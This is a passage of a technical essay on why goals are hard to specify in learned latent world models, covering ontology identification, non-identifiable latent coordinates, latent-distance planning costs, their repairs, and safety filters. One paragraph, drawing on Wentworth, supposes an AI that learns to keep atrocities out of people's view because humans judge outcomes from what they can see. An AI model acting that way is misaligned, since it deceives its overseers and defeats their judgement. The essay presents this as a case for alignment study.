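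In other cases the latent state contains the information, but nobody knows how it is encoded. Maes and colleagues also trained readouts for the angle of the block in Push-T. A linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the 192 latent numbers, reached a correlation of 0.902, and a small neural network reached 0.990. The angle is therefore in the latent state, but a weighted sum doesn't capture all of it. The researchers could train these readouts because the simulator gave them the true angle for each picture. Without those labels, an engineer would have no way to know which function of the latent numbers was the angle.

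Finally, the human concept may have no exact counterpart in the world or in any accurate model of it. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines an agent that has to locate the sister of someone who has none. Vague concepts are a more common case. A model might precisely track a bowl's tilt and its contact with a plate and still contain no boundary where the bowl stops being "on the plate", because people never fixed one.

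These obstacles need different remedies. More labelled examples help locate information the encoder kept, but they can't restore what it discarded. If the concept is unclear, people first have to decide what they mean by it.

### Diamonds, atoms and unknown formats

The diamond maximiser is a useful example because its goal has an exact definition. A carbon atom counts as diamond when it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, and the agent's score is the number of such atoms. Arbital chose this example to set aside the vagueness of human values, but still identifies two ways the designers could fail to state the goal.

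The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, a difficulty Arbital calls the unknown substrate. For example, they may define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, then discover that quarks consist of something else. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model, a difficulty Arbital calls the unknown representation.

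Arbital illustrates the second difficulty with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. The program that predicts best might contain an atom-by-atom model of the whole room. The designers can interpret the program's output because it is a prediction of the webcam's signal, but they don't know the format of anything inside the program. An engineer working with LeWorldModel is in much the same position, knowing what the input pictures and actions mean but not what the 192 numbers mean.

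One remedy is to make the agent represent the world in a format the designers chose. Arbital describes a hypothetical variant of AIXI, called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical, indivisible atoms. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it, so the utility function can count the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others.

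This solves the problem of the unknown representation but not that of the unknown substrate. Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, which AIXI-atomic can't represent directly. Its simplest remaining explanation is that its webcam is connected to an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer. Arbital doesn't attempt to predict how AIXI-atomic would behave.

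If the designer fixes the variables in advance, the objective can be readable, but the model may not be able to describe the world properly. A model that chooses its own variables may predict better, but the designer no longer knows how to write the objective. According to Arbital, this will probably cause trouble long before an agent discovers new physics, because a learning agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. Peter de Blanc, whom Pärnpuu credits with first defining the problem in 2011, proposed a method for carrying an objective over to a new model.

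### People's variables are latent too

The formal statement treats $h(s)$ as a fact that someone could in principle look up. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes this in *The Pointers Problem*. People also have world models, and they infer the existence of trees, cars and other people from the light and sound that reach them. Their values are mostly a function of these inferred things, which are latent variables in a person's model, just as $z$ is in a machine's.

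People also want these things to be true, not just to believe that they are. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago hopes the friend is living happily, even though they may never find out. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

Some variables probably have a counterpart in the learned model. Trees occur in many places, and examining one gives information about the others, so even a very different kind of mind would have reason to represent them. But a person can sincerely care about the happiness of ghosts, and no accurate model of the world will contain anything that corresponds to it.

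Wentworth describes a resulting dilemma. If an AI plans with the person's model, the objective is well defined, but the predictions may be poor. If it plans with a better model of its own, the variables in the objective may be undefined.

This also limits what people can teach an AI by rating outcomes. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide, and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures include mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. This is the same problem as the delusion box, except that the AI controls what people observe.

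Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could predict the consequences. Wentworth points out that an action may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern person's model.

A system trained on human language may already represent what people mean by "tree" or "healthy". For everyday objects, this is a good reason to expect that a correspondence between words and learned variables can be found, but the designer still has to make the cost depend on it. A planner can model its users' meaning very well and still search for whatever minimises its cost, which might be a measure of their approval. LeWorldModel learns from pictures and actions alone, so it has no words to start from.

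### Why good predictions don't fix the coordinates

One might hope that training a model well enough would push each real quantity into its own place in the latent state. LeWorldModel's training loss gives no reason to expect this. Take a trained model and rotate all its latent states by the same rotation $Q$. Then change the predictor so that it undoes the rotation, makes its usual prediction and rotates the result:

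$$\mathrm{enc}'(o) = Q\,\mathrm{enc}(o), \qquad \mathrm{pred}'(z, a) = Q\,\mathrm{pred}(Q^{-1}z, a)$$

The prediction error stays the same, because a rotation preserves distances:

$$\lVert Q\hat z_{t+1} - Qz_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2$$

The other term in the loss, SIGReg, doesn't change either, because its target is a Gaussian cloud equally wide in every direction, which is unchanged by rotation. Both models therefore have the same loss, apart from chance differences in SIGReg's random directions, so training doesn't systematically favor either one.

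An objective written for one model can still be wrong for the other. Suppose that a latent state has only two numbers, and that in the first model $z_1$ is the position of a cup along a table and $z_2$ is the brightness of a lamp. The cup is at 2 and the lamp is at 0.5, so the latent state is $(2, 0.5)$. An engineer who wants the cup at 2 writes the cost

$$c(z) = (z_1 - 2)^2$$

which is 0, as it should be. The second model is the first after a quarter turn, which changes every state $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(-z_2, z_1)$. The same scene is now $(-0.5, 2)$, and the same formula gives $(-0.5 - 2)^2 = 6.25$. Both models predict equally well, but the second planner treats a finished task as unfinished. Its cost reaches zero when the lamp's brightness is $-2$, so it would dim the lamp and ignore the cup.

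The engineer could fix the formula by writing $(z_2 - 2)^2$, but would first have to know that the model used $z_2$ to represent the cup. With 192 numbers, a rotation can also spread the information about the cup across all of them, so that no single number represents it.

Independently trained models do end up with different coordinates. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate JEPAs on different views of the same environment and found that an approximately linear map related their latent spaces. It estimated the map from pairs of pictures of the same scene, and could then transfer a classifier from one model to the other without further training. This suggests that the models learn similar structure and that an objective can be translated between them, but someone has to ground the objective in one of the models first.

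### What distance can and cannot express

When a planner is given a picture of the goal, its usual objective is to minimize the distance between the latent states of the goal picture and the current one. This avoids the rotation problem because the same encoder produces both states, so a rotation turns them together and leaves the distance unchanged.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) analyzed LeJEPA, the training method that LeWorldModel extends. They proved that, under certain conditions, perfect training recovers the true variables of the world up to a rotation or reflection. If the cost is also unaffected by rotation, the best plan in the learned latent space is the best plan in the true variables.

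The same property prevents such a cost from singling out the thing people care about. Suppose the goal in the cup example is $(2, 0.5)$. The outcome $(1, 0.5)$ has the lamp right but the cup off by 1, while $(2, 1.5)$ has the cup right but the lamp off by 1. Both are at distance 1 from the goal. A person who cares about the cup would strongly prefer the second outcome, but the guarantee covers only costs that are unaffected by rotation, and these can't favour the cup because a rotation can exchange the cup and the lamp.

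The conditions are also demanding, since the true variables must be independent and Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-jointed arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear map between the true angles and the latent state scored up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When they used recordings of the arm carrying out a task, the overall score never exceeded 0.5. Robots are often trained on task recordings, so in practice even the rotated version of the true variables may be unavailable.

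Their theorems also assume that the latent state has as many numbers as the world has variables. A Push-T scene has five variables (two coordinates for the agent, two for the block, and the block's angle), while LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 numbers. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that when the latent state is much larger than necessary, giving it a Gaussian distribution doesn't determine which part of the state contains the true variables.

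Showing the model which actions caused which changes is not enough either. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) analyses predictors that receive actions in a simple linear setting with Gaussian noise, and calls the rotational symmetry unavoidable there.

### The general result

Statisticians met this difficulty long before world models. Factor analysis explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes the rotation of these factors as an old example of something that data can't determine. Independent component analysis can recover the hidden factors if they are independent and not Gaussian, and if the measurements are linear mixtures of them.

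A camera image isn't a linear mixture of the things in front of the camera, so the result for linear mixtures doesn't carry over. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they gave ways to construct them.

A simple version uses height and weight, which are related because taller people tend to be heavier. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the new variable is independent of height, because the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. Height and this percentile together still contain all the original information. A method that looks only for independent variables would accept this pair, but it would equally accept weight paired with the percentile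 of each person's height among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version that applies to learned representations. For any two or more independent hidden variables $z$, there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but each component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$. Either $z$ or $f(z)$ can therefore explain the same pictures. A method that uses only the pictures can't determine which explanation is true, and a representation that separates the components of $z$ mixes those of $f(z)$, and vice versa. This result is more general than the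 rotation example because it doesn't require Gaussian variables.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using seven sets of images and six methods designed to separate the hidden variables. The random seed and the training settings seemed to affect the result more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without access to the true variables.

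The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. World models also learn from sequences and actions, which contain more information than separate pictures, and under some conditions a model can recover individual variables. But even then, the variables are unlabeled. *DSReg* (2026), a training method with such a guarantee, recovers them in an unknown order and with unknown signs, so someone still has to find out which variable describes the cup and which sign means left.

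The extent of this ambiguity is also an open question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have variables that can be translated into one another, or whether one could use concepts that the other can't express.

### What a solution has to deliver

The missing information has to come from outside the prediction loss, and sometimes a little is enough. In the cup example, an engineer could take two photographs that differ only in the cup's position, at 2 and at 0. The second model encodes them as $(-0.5, 2)$ and $(-0.5, 0)$. Only the second number differs, and the engineer knows that only the cup moved, so the second number encodes the cup's position. Labelled examples, measured positions and variables built into the model in advance supply the same kind of knowledge. When the encoder is nonlinear, as in real systems, the direction that encodes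 the cup's position in one scene may not do so in another, so the engineer needs many more examples.

The translation $\varphi$ also has to work on predicted latent states, because a planner scores candidate plans before executing them. A readout that is accurate on encoded images may still fail on the slightly different vectors that the predictor produces.

High average accuracy isn't sufficient either. If the estimated utility of every candidate plan is within $\varepsilon$ of its true utility, the planner's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best candidate, because the planner can overrate its choice by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best by at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee fails if even a few candidates have large errors, because the planner searches for the highest estimate. A readout that is badly wrong about one candidate in a thousand would be wrong about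 roughly nine of the 9,000 evaluated to produce one plan on Push-T, and any that it overrates would have a good chance of being selected.

The translation of the objective into learned variables has to be checked or redone whenever the model changes, because retraining can rearrange the latent state without changing the model's predictions. The objective may then refer to something else, and a test of prediction accuracy would not reveal this.

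The agent also needs a way to proceed when nothing in its model fully matches its specification. Hibbard's agent either fails when it finds no match or keeps learning in the hope of finding one. Partial matches are harder to handle. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and no amount of data will settle whether a diamond maximiser should count it. Arbital discusses having the agent ask its programmers in such cases, but then the agent needs to know which part of its model represents a programmer.

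## Goals given as images and scored by distance in latent space

If the designer gives the planner a picture of the goal, they don't have to translate latent numbers into named quantities. The planner scores a predicted latent state by its distance from the picture's latent state. Rotating the latent space doesn't change this distance, so nobody needs to know which numbers describe an object such as a cup.

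The designer has to assume that the agent is closer to reaching the goal when the latent vector of its state is closer to the goal's. The planner uses these distances only to rank candidates, so they can be wrong as long as their order is right.

Klindt and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on their simulated two-jointed arm. They drew a straight line in latent space from a start picture to a goal picture and found the real pictures nearest to points along it. The arm's path was about as short as the ideal one when the encoder had learned from evenly spread joint angles, but longer when it had learned from recordings of the arm at work.

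Even if the latent space perfectly recovered the true variables, distance would not be a reliable score for progress toward the goal. In the Two-Room task (usually written TwoRoom), the true variables are the two coordinates of a dot, and the straight line between two positions can run through a wall, so the distance can understate how far the dot must travel.

### Latent distance in two rooms

The assumption is easy to test in TwoRoom because the image depends only on the dot's position. Researchers can place the dot anywhere, encode the image and compare latent distance with true distance.

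*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) starts from a published reproduction of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Singh tested whether the predictor was responsible for the drop, since its errors grow along a plan. When the predictor was run forward along recorded actions, its error after 75 steps was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The planner never plans more than 25 steps ahead, so the predictor was accurate enough for it.

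The cost was much worse. Singh encoded pictures of 7,140 pairs of positions and grouped them by true distance:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As true distance to the goal increases, latent distance rises quickly, flattens, and then falls slightly. The overall correlation between the two is 0.43. A planner far from the goal can therefore improve its score by moving farther away, and 26 of the 37 failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they began.

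Singh doesn't explain the plateau, but its height is close to what would be expected from the training loss. SIGReg pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each of 192 dimensions, and two independent draws from that distribution are about $\sqrt{2 \times 192} \approx 19.6$ apart. So beyond short range, the latent states for two positions in the arena are about as far apart as those for two unrelated images.

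The latent state already contained the information needed for a better planning objective. A linear readout recovered the dot's position from it with an $R^2$ of 0.99 (1 is perfect) and a mean error of 1.7 units. When Singh used the distance between decoded positions as the objective, with the encoder and predictor frozen, success on the far goals rose from 26% to 88%. Another objective, which estimates the number of steps between two states, raised it to 98%.

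Singh also compared four trained models. The better a model's latent distance matched the order of true distances, the more far goals the planner reached, from 14% to 80%. One-step prediction accuracy was a poor guide to planning success in the three models for which it was measured. The planner reached 80% of the far goals with the least accurate of the three, 26% with the most accurate and 14% with the one in between. Each model came from a single training run and several settings differed between them, so the comparison can't show why some latent distances were better than others.

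### An exact simulator does not help

In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), You, Tao and colleagues found the same failure in a LeWorldModel they trained themselves. They tested 300 start-goal pairs at each separation, always with the start and goal in different rooms. Success fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. In every failed attempt, the dot got stuck in one region for the rest of the run.

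Maps of the cost show a basin around the goal, but also separate basins far away, some of them in corners of the starting room. For one goal examined closely, the cost ordered positions almost correctly within 12 pixels of the goal (a rank correlation of 0.91), but over the whole arena its rank correlation with the length of the shortest path was −0.17.

To test the cost separately from the predictor, You and colleagues replaced the predictor with the simulator. The simulator carried out each candidate plan and the encoder processed the resulting picture, so the planner scored true outcomes. On 100 pairs at each separation, success under the original cost fell slightly, from 92% to 84% at 25 steps and from 24% to 19% at 75.

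At 25 steps, planning with the learned predictor solved 11 pairs that planning with the simulator did not. In all of them, the dot stopped beside the doorway. From there, moving towards the goal first raises the true cost, which drops again only close to the goal. You and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned predictor sometimes happen to give the right move a low cost, which exact predictions would not do.

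Quadrupling the number of search candidates didn't help much either. Success at the longest separation rose by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of the four tasks.

Other encoders have the problem too, to a degree that varies by task. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) mapped the distances produced by two pretrained image encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2, in a similar room and a U-shaped maze. Both encoders gave low costs to some positions on the wrong side of a wall. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, however, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that DINO-WM, which uses DINOv2, still reached 94% of TwoRoom goals 50 steps away, against 56% for LeWorldModel. On Reacher, DINO-WM reached 20% and LeWorldModel 72%, so a designer can't tell from one task whether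 an encoder's distances will work on another.

### Adding up short distances

Latent distance is reliable at short range, so one remedy is to build long distances from short ones. You et al. call their version the Neighborhood Graph Cost, and it needs no retraining.

1. Before planning, the encoder processes 5,000 training pictures, each from a different recording. Their latent states $v_1, \dots, v_{5000}$ become the nodes of a graph.
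2. An edge joins two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the edge is the latent distance between them.
3. A standard algorithm computes $D_{ij}$, the length of the shortest path along edges between every pair of nodes.
4. During planning, the software finds the four nodes nearest to the goal $z_g$ and the four nearest to a plan's predicted end state $\hat z_H$.
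5. The cost of the plan is the shortest route from one to the other through these nodes:

$$C = \min_{i,j} \big[\, \lVert \hat z_H - v_i \rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - z_g \rVert \,\big]$$

If the predicted end state and the goal are already close neighbours, the cost is simply the distance between them.

Suppose the dot is beside the dividing wall and the goal is just behind it. The two latent states may be close, but if no edge crosses the wall, the shortest path runs through images of the dot moving to the doorway and back along the other side. The cost then falls as the dot moves toward the doorway.

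With this cost function, success on TwoRoom was 99.8% at 25 steps, 100% at 50 and 95% at 75. Replacing the predictor with the simulator raised success at 75 steps to 100%, so the remaining failures there came from prediction errors. On Reacher, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 81% to 100%. A single search took at most 7% longer than before.

The graph also adds a penalty when a predicted state lies far from all the training pictures, so it may have helped simply by stopping the planner from choosing plans that the predictor gets wrong. You et al. tested this by keeping the nodes and the penalty but replacing $D_{ij}$ with the straight-line distance between the same nodes. Success at 75 steps was then 41%, compared with 95% using $D_{ij}$, so most of the gain came from measuring distance along the graph.

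The method depends on having no false edges. In one graph, built for a model from another training run, two edges crossed the wall. The success rate was 16% on the 33 test pairs whose shortest path used those edges and 96% on the other 67. Allowing 60 neighbours per node instead of 15 also produced edges through the wall, and success at 75 steps fell from 96% to 45%. In TwoRoom, a researcher can find the bad edges by drawing the graph on a floor plan, but there is no such plan for a robot in a kitchen.

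Tasks that involve contact remain hard. For goals 100 steps away, the graph cost raised success from 35% to 51% on Cube and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. With the simulator as predictor, success was 74% and 36%, so prediction errors explain only part of the shortfall. You and colleagues point out that a gripper holding a cube can lift it, but one a few millimetres away can't. If the encoder places these two states close together, they will also be close in the graph. The graph's edges also have the same length in both directions, even though knocking a block off a table is much easier than putting it back.

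### Nearness and reachability

Singh's two replacement costs measure how near two states are in position and how many steps apart they are, which are easy to confuse. The first is the distance between decoded positions. The second comes from a small network, which Singh calls a temporal head, that estimates the number of steps between two latent states. Singh trained it without position data, on pairs of frames from the same recording labelled with the number of frames between them.

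Planning worked better with the temporal head than with the position readout, even though the temporal head predicted straight-line distance less accurately, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.99. To find out why, Singh compared pairs of positions in the same room with pairs the same straight-line distance apart but on opposite sides of the wall. The temporal head's estimate was on average 24% higher for pairs separated by the wall. Plain latent distance was 4% lower for them, so it slightly favoured positions across the wall from the goal.

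| Cost | Across the wall, relative to same room | Far goals reached, reproduction | Far goals reached, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.96 | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated steps apart | 1.24 | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, planning improves as the cost reflects the wall more fully, which fits the idea that a planner needs information about reachability. However, the last improvement is only five more successes in 50 attempts, on one task. The graph from You and colleagues, which also routes around walls, is better evidence because they tested it on more pairs and several trained models.

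The ranking is different with the original LeWorldModel weights, where the temporal head reached 34% of the far goals and the plain position readout reached 70%. Singh attributes this to the head having learned from encoded pictures but having to score predicted states, which stray further from real encodings in the original model. The head's average error on that model rose from 10.4 frames on encoded pictures to 18.0 on predicted states, but hardly changed on the reproduction. A linear readout also makes mistakes on unfamiliar vectors, but a neural network can make much larger ones.

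This can't be the whole explanation, since the 34% came from a head that Singh had retrained on predicted states too. Its error was 7.4 frames on encoded pictures and 8.2 on predicted states, yet it still lost by a wide margin. Evidently, a head with a small average error can still make large errors on the candidates that a search finds.

### Reshaping the encoder

Instead of replacing the distance formula, researchers can train the encoder so that the formula works. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalised bends in the path that a recording traces through latent space. For three consecutive latent states, the two movements between them are $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ and $v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}$. The penalty is

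$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}$$

which is 0 when both movements point the same way and 2 when the second reverses the first. If a possible route from one state to another is a straight line in latent space, the distance between its ends is also the length of the route. A U-shaped corridor, for example, would unfold into something like a straight one, with its two ends far apart.

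The penalty also makes gradient-based planning easier because it smooths the cost. In tests with a gradient planner and a small encoder trained from scratch, straightening raised success from 68% to 97% in a room with a wall, from 89% to 97% in a U-shaped maze and from 70% to 83% on Push-T. Although the training recordings contained inefficient routes, the latent distances after straightening closely matched the smallest number of steps to the goal in the mazes. On Push-T goals 50 steps away, the best straightened model with the ordinary cost succeeded only 33% of the time.

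Wang and colleagues also built a maze in which touching the right-hand wall moves the agent instantly to the left side, so two places that look far apart are one step from each other. In their example, the straightened model's plan uses the teleport, which suggests its distances reflect how the maze works as well as how it looks.

Straightening doesn't help everywhere. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, added the penalty to LeWorldModel and found that its effect depended on the task. A possible reason is that it pushes consecutive latent movements into line even when the agent turns. Their alternative compares pairs of actions with the latent movements they cause:

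$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGS}} = \text{average over } t \neq s \text{ of } \big[\cos(v_t, v_s) - \cos(a_t, a_s)\big]^2$$

Actions in the same direction should move the latent state in the same direction, and a right-angle turn should remain a right angle in latent space. With 128 candidates per round, this gave success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than LeWorldModel's and up to 12.6 points higher than the straightened version's.

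### Training distance to count steps

In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) defined a penalty of 1 for every step on which the agent is not at the goal. They then trained the encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the total penalty for getting from one to the other. Their training data were random movements, so a typical recording takes far more steps than necessary. The training loss therefore weights errors unequally, which pulls the estimates towards the best routes in the data rather than the average ones.

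In a room with a wall, this raised success from 55% to 63% when the agent took small steps and from 89% to 94% when it took larger ones. In mazes it lowered success from 54% to 49%. A version with a quasi-distance, which can differ between the way there and the way back, did better in all three settings, with 71% for small steps, 96% for larger steps and 63% in mazes. It helped even where both directions take equally long, so the researchers attribute the improvement to its more flexible formula.

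Distant goals remained a weak point. The method discounts later steps, so long distances get similar values. With a discount of 0.98 per step, for example, 100 steps count as about 43 and 200 steps as about 49, so a small error in the network can reverse their order.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos left the encoder frozen and trained a small adapter network that transforms latent states just before the planner compares them. They began with starting positions close to the goal, where latent distance already works without the adapter. Using the planner's successful attempts from these positions, they trained the adapter to give later images in an attempt a lower cost than earlier ones. Then they moved the starting positions outward and repeated the process. Success on new goals rose from 54% to 98% in a room with a wall and from 82% to 96% in the U-shaped maze. In the 23 cases where the room's wall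 blocked the straight path, successes rose from 4 to 22.

The method didn't require anyone to label progress, but it took 6,121 attempts for the room alone. It also needs a signal that the agent has reached the goal and a way to start the agent from chosen positions, both of which are easy to arrange in a simulator. For a goal like "the kitchen is clean", someone would have to solve the grounding problem to provide the success signal.

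### Comparing fewer directions

Plain distance counts every latent direction equally. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* argues that many of those directions contain noise, since SIGReg demands equal variance in all 192 even when the scene has only a few variables. The method fits a linear rule for how latent states change from one step to the next:

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise covariance} = I - AA^\top$$

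The second equation follows from the assumption that the latent states have a standard Gaussian distribution at every step, so noise must restore the variance that $A$ removes. The method then keeps the $k$ directions with the least noise and measures distance only in those.

With plans twice the usual length, this raised success from 60% to 97% on TwoRoom and from 42% to 97% in a U-shaped maze. Projecting onto random directions gave no comparable gain. The improvement was marginal on Push-T, Cube and Reacher, and Push-T needed all the directions.

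Of these repairs, projection comes closest to selecting the features that matter, but it selects them by predictability. It could easily keep a lamp's unchanging brightness throughout a recording, and it might drop a cup that people sometimes knock over, because the cup is less predictable.

### Planning through subgoals

If distance works only at short range, the planner could aim for a series of nearby targets. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) tried this by adding a second predictor to LeWorldModel. The second predictor takes larger steps and proposes intermediate latent states for the ordinary planner to reach. On Push-T goals 50 steps away, this lowered the success rate from 53% to 39%.

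The main problem was the upper-level search. It looked for any sequence of large steps whose predicted end was close to the goal, and often found one whose first subgoal was useless as a target. When the researchers instead gave the ordinary planner true intermediate states from the recording, it succeeded in 73% of attempts. Keeping the search near large steps that occur in the training data, and following the resulting subgoals in order, raised success to 64%. At 75 steps, the best constrained version reached 33%, compared with 18% for the ordinary planner.

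*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) separates generating subgoals from handling local reachability more thoroughly, using a different part of the system for each. It reports significantly better results than earlier methods, but its planning is slower.

Unlike in the cup task, where people picked the intermediate photographs, the system chooses them here, so a person who looks only at the final picture no longer knows everything the agent will aim for.

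### How much of the objective people still specify

With all of these repairs, the user still picks the goal image and can change it without retraining anything. The repairs differ in who or what determines how far a state is from that image.

| Cost | What people specify besides the picture | What the data and training determine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain latent distance | The distance formula | Which differences between scenes count as large |
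| Distance between decoded positions | The quantity to compare and the formula | How to read the quantity from the latent state |
| Neighbourhood graph | The formula for short distances and the rule for edges | Which states connect to which |
| Straightened encoder | The formula and the penalty on bends | Distances, through the encoder |
| Encoder trained to count steps | One unit of cost per step | Distances, through the encoder |
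| Temporal head or adapter | The kind of example to learn from | The cost itself |
| Projection | The formula and the number of directions | Which directions count |
| Subgoals | The final cost | The intermediate targets |

The decoded-position cost is the easiest to understand. An engineer can see that it compares positions and could change it to compare only the horizontal coordinate. It is also the only one that requires someone to choose a quantity and label examples of it.

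A temporal head is at the other extreme, because an engineer can't edit its weights by hand. In this respect it resembles the learned reward models that a separate objective was supposed to avoid. But its training target is simple, and anyone with recordings can check its estimates against the actual number of steps. No such independent measure exists for a person's judgement of a good outcome. The graph falls in between, since an engineer can inspect a path picture by picture and delete a bad edge.

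Scoring by reachability also favors arriving in as few steps as possible, even if nobody stated that preference. This is harmless in an empty maze, but in a house the shortest route from the sink to the table may pass through a spot where a dog is sleeping.

### What a picture leaves out

A goal image can't indicate which of its features matter. In the Cube task, an attempt succeeds if the cube ends within four centimetres of its target, wherever the arm is. But the goal image also shows the arm, so a plan that puts the cube in the right place and leaves the arm elsewhere gets a worse score than it should.

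The opposite problem occurs when a feature that decides success makes too little difference to the latent state. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) studied a task in which a robot stacks cubes and its hand has to end within 2 centimetres of the goal position. A linear readout of the hand's position from LeWorldModel's latent state had a typical error of 3.2 centimetres. Adding the hand's true position to the training loss cut this to 0.14 centimetres, but success didn't improve until the training also covered the position of the stacked cube, and then it rose only from 30% to 35%. The training made those positions easier to recover, but the planner's objective still summed differences across the whole latent state, with no extra weight for the ones that decide success.

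A designer might try to supply the weights by hand:

$$C = \sum_i w_i \,(\hat z_i - z_{g,i})^2$$

But unequal weights bring back the grounding problem that using a goal image avoided. There may also be no single weight for the cup, because each component may mix several true variables, as *DSReg* notes.

Some of this difficulty does not show up in benchmarks. In the tests of LeWorldModel, the start and goal images come from the same recording, so the lighting and background match. If someone photographs a tidy kitchen in the morning and starts the robot in the evening, the goal includes morning light that the robot cannot restore. The planner may then choose whatever actions make the room look most like it did in the morning light.

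Prohibitions are even harder to express as images. Sobal and colleagues showed that a planner can avoid a given state if the designer reverses the sign of the distance, but "don't break anything" rules out every state in which something is broken, and no single picture can represent them all. Using a picture of one broken vase as a state to avoid would also push the agent away from everything else in the picture, including the room.

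A goal image also contains no information about time. LeWorldModel's cost function scores only the predicted state at the end of a 25-step plan. You et al. counted an attempt as a success at the first step that met the criterion, so a dot that crossed the goal and kept going would count. To express "keep the door shut", a designer has to score a condition at every step, and the sum of those scores still ends at the planning horizon. If an agent props the door against a weak latch and the door would swing open 100 steps later, a 25-step plan includes no penalty for that.

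## Goals and safety limits read from the latent state by trained classifiers

An engineer can use labelled examples to indicate that the cup matters and the lamp doesn't, which a goal image can't show. The engineer can train a readout on those examples, as Singh did for the dot's position, and then write the objective in terms of the readout's output.

Suppose a robot should put a cup at a position $p$ without spilling anything. People record where the cup is in a few thousand pictures and mark the pictures in which something has spilled. The frozen encoder turns each picture into a latent state $z_i$, and the engineer fits a function that reproduces the labels $y_i$. The simplest choice is a weighted sum, with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

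$$\sum_i \big(w^\top z_i + b - y_i\big)^2$$

For yes-or-no labels the engineer trains a classifier instead, which outputs a score or a probability. With a readout $\varphi_{\text{cup}}$ for the cup's position and a classifier $\varphi_{\text{spill}}$ for the probability of a spill, the cost of a predicted state could be

$$c(\hat z) = \lVert \varphi_{\text{cup}}(\hat z) - p \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \varphi_{\text{spill}}(\hat z)$$

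An engineer can read this formula and can change the target $p$ or raise the weight $\lambda$ without retraining anything. But the two functions in it are learned, so if nobody labelled a picture of milk on a white tablecloth, the engineer can't tell from the formula how the agent will score one.

A large enough gain on the task can also outweigh the penalty for a spill. A designer who wants a limit that no gain can outweigh can use a safety filter, a separate component that checks every proposed action and replaces those that would lead to failure. A latent safety filter makes this check in a world model's latent space.

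### A limit on spilled sweets

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Writing this limit by hand would require the position of every sweet and a model of how a soft bag deforms, so the researchers used labelled pictures instead.

1. They trained a world model, DINO-WM, on 1,300 recordings of the arm and the bag. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without a spill in 150 and spilled sweets in the other 150.
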